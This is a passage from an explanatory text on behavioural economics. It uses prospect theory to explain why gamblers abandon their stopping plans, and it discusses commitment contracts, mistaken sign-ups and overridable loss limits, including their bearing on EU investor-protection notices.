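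Heimer and colleagues explain the pattern by prospect theory, in which people measure outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and give small probabilities too much weight. Suppose a woman can make two fair bets of $10. She values a gain of x dollars at x^0.88 and a loss of x dollars at −x^0.88, and she treats a 1/2 chance as 0.42 and a 1/4 chance as 0.29. She plans to make the second bet only if she wins the first, which gives her a 1/4 chance of winning $20 and a 1/2 chance of losing $10.

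| When she decides | Value of betting | Value of not betting |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, with the plan to stop after a loss | 0.9 | 0 |
| After winning $10 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| After losing $10 | −5.9 | −7.6 |

At first, the 1/4 chance of $20 attracts her because she overweights it. After a win, her chance of reaching $20 is 1/2, which she no longer overweights, so she keeps her $10. After a loss, she bets again because she might get back to zero. By her initial preferences, this behavior is worth −0.9, which is worse than not betting. As with the stepping agent, the plan is best, the naive result is worst, and a sophisticated chooser who can't bind herself doesn't start.

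This explanation requires her to keep measuring from where she began. The economist Alex Imas, one of the paper's authors, had earlier found that people take more risk after a loss on paper, but less once they have paid it. Paying the loss seems to move the starting point to the present. The stepping agent's starting point moves with every step, so losses on paper are a poor model of its walk, although both show how a reference point can reverse a plan.

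How the question is phrased also matters. In another study, Heimer and colleagues waited until each of 160 participants had won or lost the first bet, then asked for the most they would be willing to win or lose in total. The answers again implied stopping sooner after losses than after gains, much like the original plans, so asking about the final result was enough to bring back the earlier preference. Heimer and colleagues take this as a reason to judge people's welfare by their plans. The experiment supports the claim that the two ways of asking produce different choices, but favouring one of them requires a further judgement about whose standpoint should count.

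### Who pays to be bound

A person who signs a contract to restrict her own choices gives evidence that she expects her preferences to change. Field studies have found that some people sign such contracts, but often not many. Halevy reports that 28 per cent of subjects in Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) showed a bias towards the present when answering hypothetical questions, and that these subjects were more likely to open savings accounts that restricted withdrawals. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers a contract to put money into an account as a commitment to quit, and only 11 per cent accepted. In a study of pay by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2010), 35 per cent of workers chose a scheme that bound them.

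The share of smokers who accept a contract does not measure the share whose preferences shift. Naive and resolute smokers see no need for a contract, and a sophisticated smoker may refuse one to stay flexible, though all three might have the same cravings. The 89 per cent who declined could therefore include many people whose preferences reverse, and the take-up rate alone does not show how many of them knew this about themselves.

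Some people who sign a commitment contract may not want to be bound. Strack and Taubinsky cite Carrera and colleagues (2022) for the warning that people often make substantial errors when deciding whether to sign. When few people want a contract, even a small error rate can greatly inflate the number who sign. Suppose that 10 smokers in 100 want one and that everyone has a one-in-ten chance of choosing wrongly. On average, 9 of those 10 would sign, and so would 9 of the other 90. Half of the 18 signers would have signed by mistake, making self-knowledge look almost twice as common as it was.

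Other evidence suggests that the choice to commit is not entirely a mistake. In the effort experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, people who seemed to favour the present more also had a stronger demand for commitment. Studies that estimate both people's inconsistency and their awareness of it typically find that they foresee only part of the change in their preferences. This is roughly what we would expect from projection bias, and the example of the stepping agent showed that a partial forecast may help little.

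Heimer and colleagues found the same mixture of foresight and error among their gamblers. People were 13 percentage points more likely to accept the first of 26 bets when they could set binding limits than when they could not. Some of them must have doubted that they would stop when they meant to. Telling participants that every plan had an expected gain of zero made no difference to how many accepted, so the limits were not attractive merely because people thought a clever plan would earn money.

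In a further experiment with 149 people, everyone set limits, and some then learned that they could override them. Those people accepted the first bet as readily as people whose limits were binding, but 80.7 per cent of them kept betting when they reached a limit. Under wise choice, even the stepping agent started only if it had a better than even chance of keeping its plan. These gamblers kept to their limits less than a fifth of the time, so many of them seem to have started because they overestimated how likely they were to keep to a plan that nothing enforced.

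The result matters for rules meant to protect investors. European law requires brokers and wealth managers to tell clients when a portfolio has fallen 10 per cent since the start of the quarter, which works much like a loss limit that the client can ignore. Heimer and colleagues warn that such a notice may encourage people to buy risky assets they would otherwise avoid, because they expect to sell when the notice arrives. They did not test the rule itself, and investors warned about their savings may behave differently from people betting 50 cents at a time.
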